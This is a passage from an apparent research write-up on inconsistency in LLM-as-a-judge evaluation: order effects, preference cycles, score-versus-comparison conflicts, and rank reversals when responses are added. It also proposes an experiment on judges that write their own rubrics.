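Researchers have studied cycles in AI judges much more than rank reversals. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. The researchers counted the pairs whose verdict changed when the order was swapped. They also calculated the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking.

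When all six answers came from the same model, even the most consistent judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gave contradictory verdicts on 25.0% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. That is 3.75 of the 15 pairs per question, and each needs at least one verdict corrected to make the judgments consistent. Gemini needed 4.08 corrections per question in total, so only about 0.33 came from contradictions between different pairs. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from presentation order. Human graders needed 6.52 corrections, 4.98 of them for disagreements over swapped pairs, but different people judged the two orders, so those disagreements may not be due to order alone.

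A stronger judge tends to have fewer cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer with GPT-4o than with Llama-3.1-8B. Asking judges to reason before ranking pairs produced more cycles, even though it improved accuracy.

Judges can also score one response higher but prefer the other in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found such conflicts in 23.32% of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B as judge. The paper attributes some of these conflicts to the five-point scale, on which many unequal responses get the same score. Using a finer scale and averaging its scores, weighted by the judge's probabilities, reduced conflicts to 14.89% of pairs. The share of response sets with cycles or inconsistent ties fell from 15.22% to 4.40% when a program combined the judge's probabilities from both orders of each pair.

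A conflict between a judge's scores and its comparisons resembles a rank reversal, because the judge scores each response alone and compares responses side by side. But the instructions and the answer format also change, so the presence of the other response may not be the cause.

Cycles can also produce a rank reversal if a program ranks responses by their number of wins. Suppose a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. With only X and Y in the set, X leads. Adding Z gives each response one win. Adding a copy of Z then gives Y two wins and leaves X with one, so Y ranks above X even though the judge still prefers X in a direct comparison. This kind of reversal can't happen if the judge's preferences contain no cycles or ties.

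### Testing a judge that writes its own rubric

Feng and colleagues suspected that judges use different criteria for different pairs of answers to the same question, which they call situational preference. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, contradictions after a swap fell by 16.1%, and the corrections needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%.

This fits their explanation, but any written rubric might make a judge more careful. The comparison lacks a version in which the judge writes a new rubric for each pair. If that version were as consistent as the fixed rubric, shifting criteria could not be the cause.

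No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding or removing a response makes a judge that writes its own rubric reverse its ranking of two others. To test this, a researcher could start with pairs of responses, X and Y, that a judge scores about equally. The judge would read each pair with one of several third responses: an unrelated answer, a near-copy of X, a near-copy of Y, or a decoy that is worse than X in every way but better than Y in one way. Each time, the judge would write and weight a rubric, then score all three responses. The researcher would shuffle the order of the responses and repeat each set many times.

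Random rescoring would make X and Y switch places in some repeats of the same set. Let $p$ be the share of runs in which X leads with one third response, and $q$ the share with another. Two runs with different third responses disagree more often than two runs with the same one, and the average excess is

$$\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

If the third response lowers X's chance of leading from 60% to 40%, the excess is only 4 percentage points. Counting switches would make this large effect look small, so the researcher should compare $p$ and $q$ directly.

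The same experiment could show whether the criteria, weights or scores cause the reversals. The researcher could reuse the criteria from a run with one third response in a run with a different one, and let the judge write new weights and scores. If the reversals disappear, the criteria caused them. If they remain, the researcher could reuse the weights too. Reversals that then disappear came from the weights, and any that are left must come from the scores.

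### When a new response reveals a missing criterion

Defenders of rubrics written from the responses can reply that some reversals correct a mistake. Suppose a judge compares Answer A, which gives the true reason for the choice of Canberra, with a tidy, friendly version of Answer D, which praises the city's harbour. The judge's first rubric requires only a detailed reason, so D wins on style. Then a third answer mentions that Canberra lies well inland. The judge adds a heavily weighted criterion that the reason must be true, and ranks A first.

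This reversal is an improvement, because it already mattered whether the reason was true before anyone wrote the third answer. A developer can check whether a reversal is an improvement by removing the third answer and asking whether the new criterion should stay. If it should, the judge can add it to the rubric and rescore every answer, and the corrected order no longer depends on the third answer. In training, the developer can collect such criteria between rounds and keep the rubric fixed within each group.

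The reply is weaker when the third response reveals nothing about the other two. When Z's score falls from 5 to 0 in the standardised example, we learn nothing new about what makes X or Y good. At most, we learn that scores on criterion 2 can vary more widely, which doesn't justify cutting the value of a 2-point advantage on that criterion by two thirds.

A new response can also lead a judge to add a bad criterion. If an answer lists Canberra's population, area and altitude, a judge might require all three, although the user asked only what the capital is and why it was chosen. In three of the four cases that Shen and colleagues tested, rubrics based on sample responses did slightly worse than no rubric. A judge therefore shouldn't add a criterion just because a response prompted it. It still has to weigh how much meeting the criterion would help the user.
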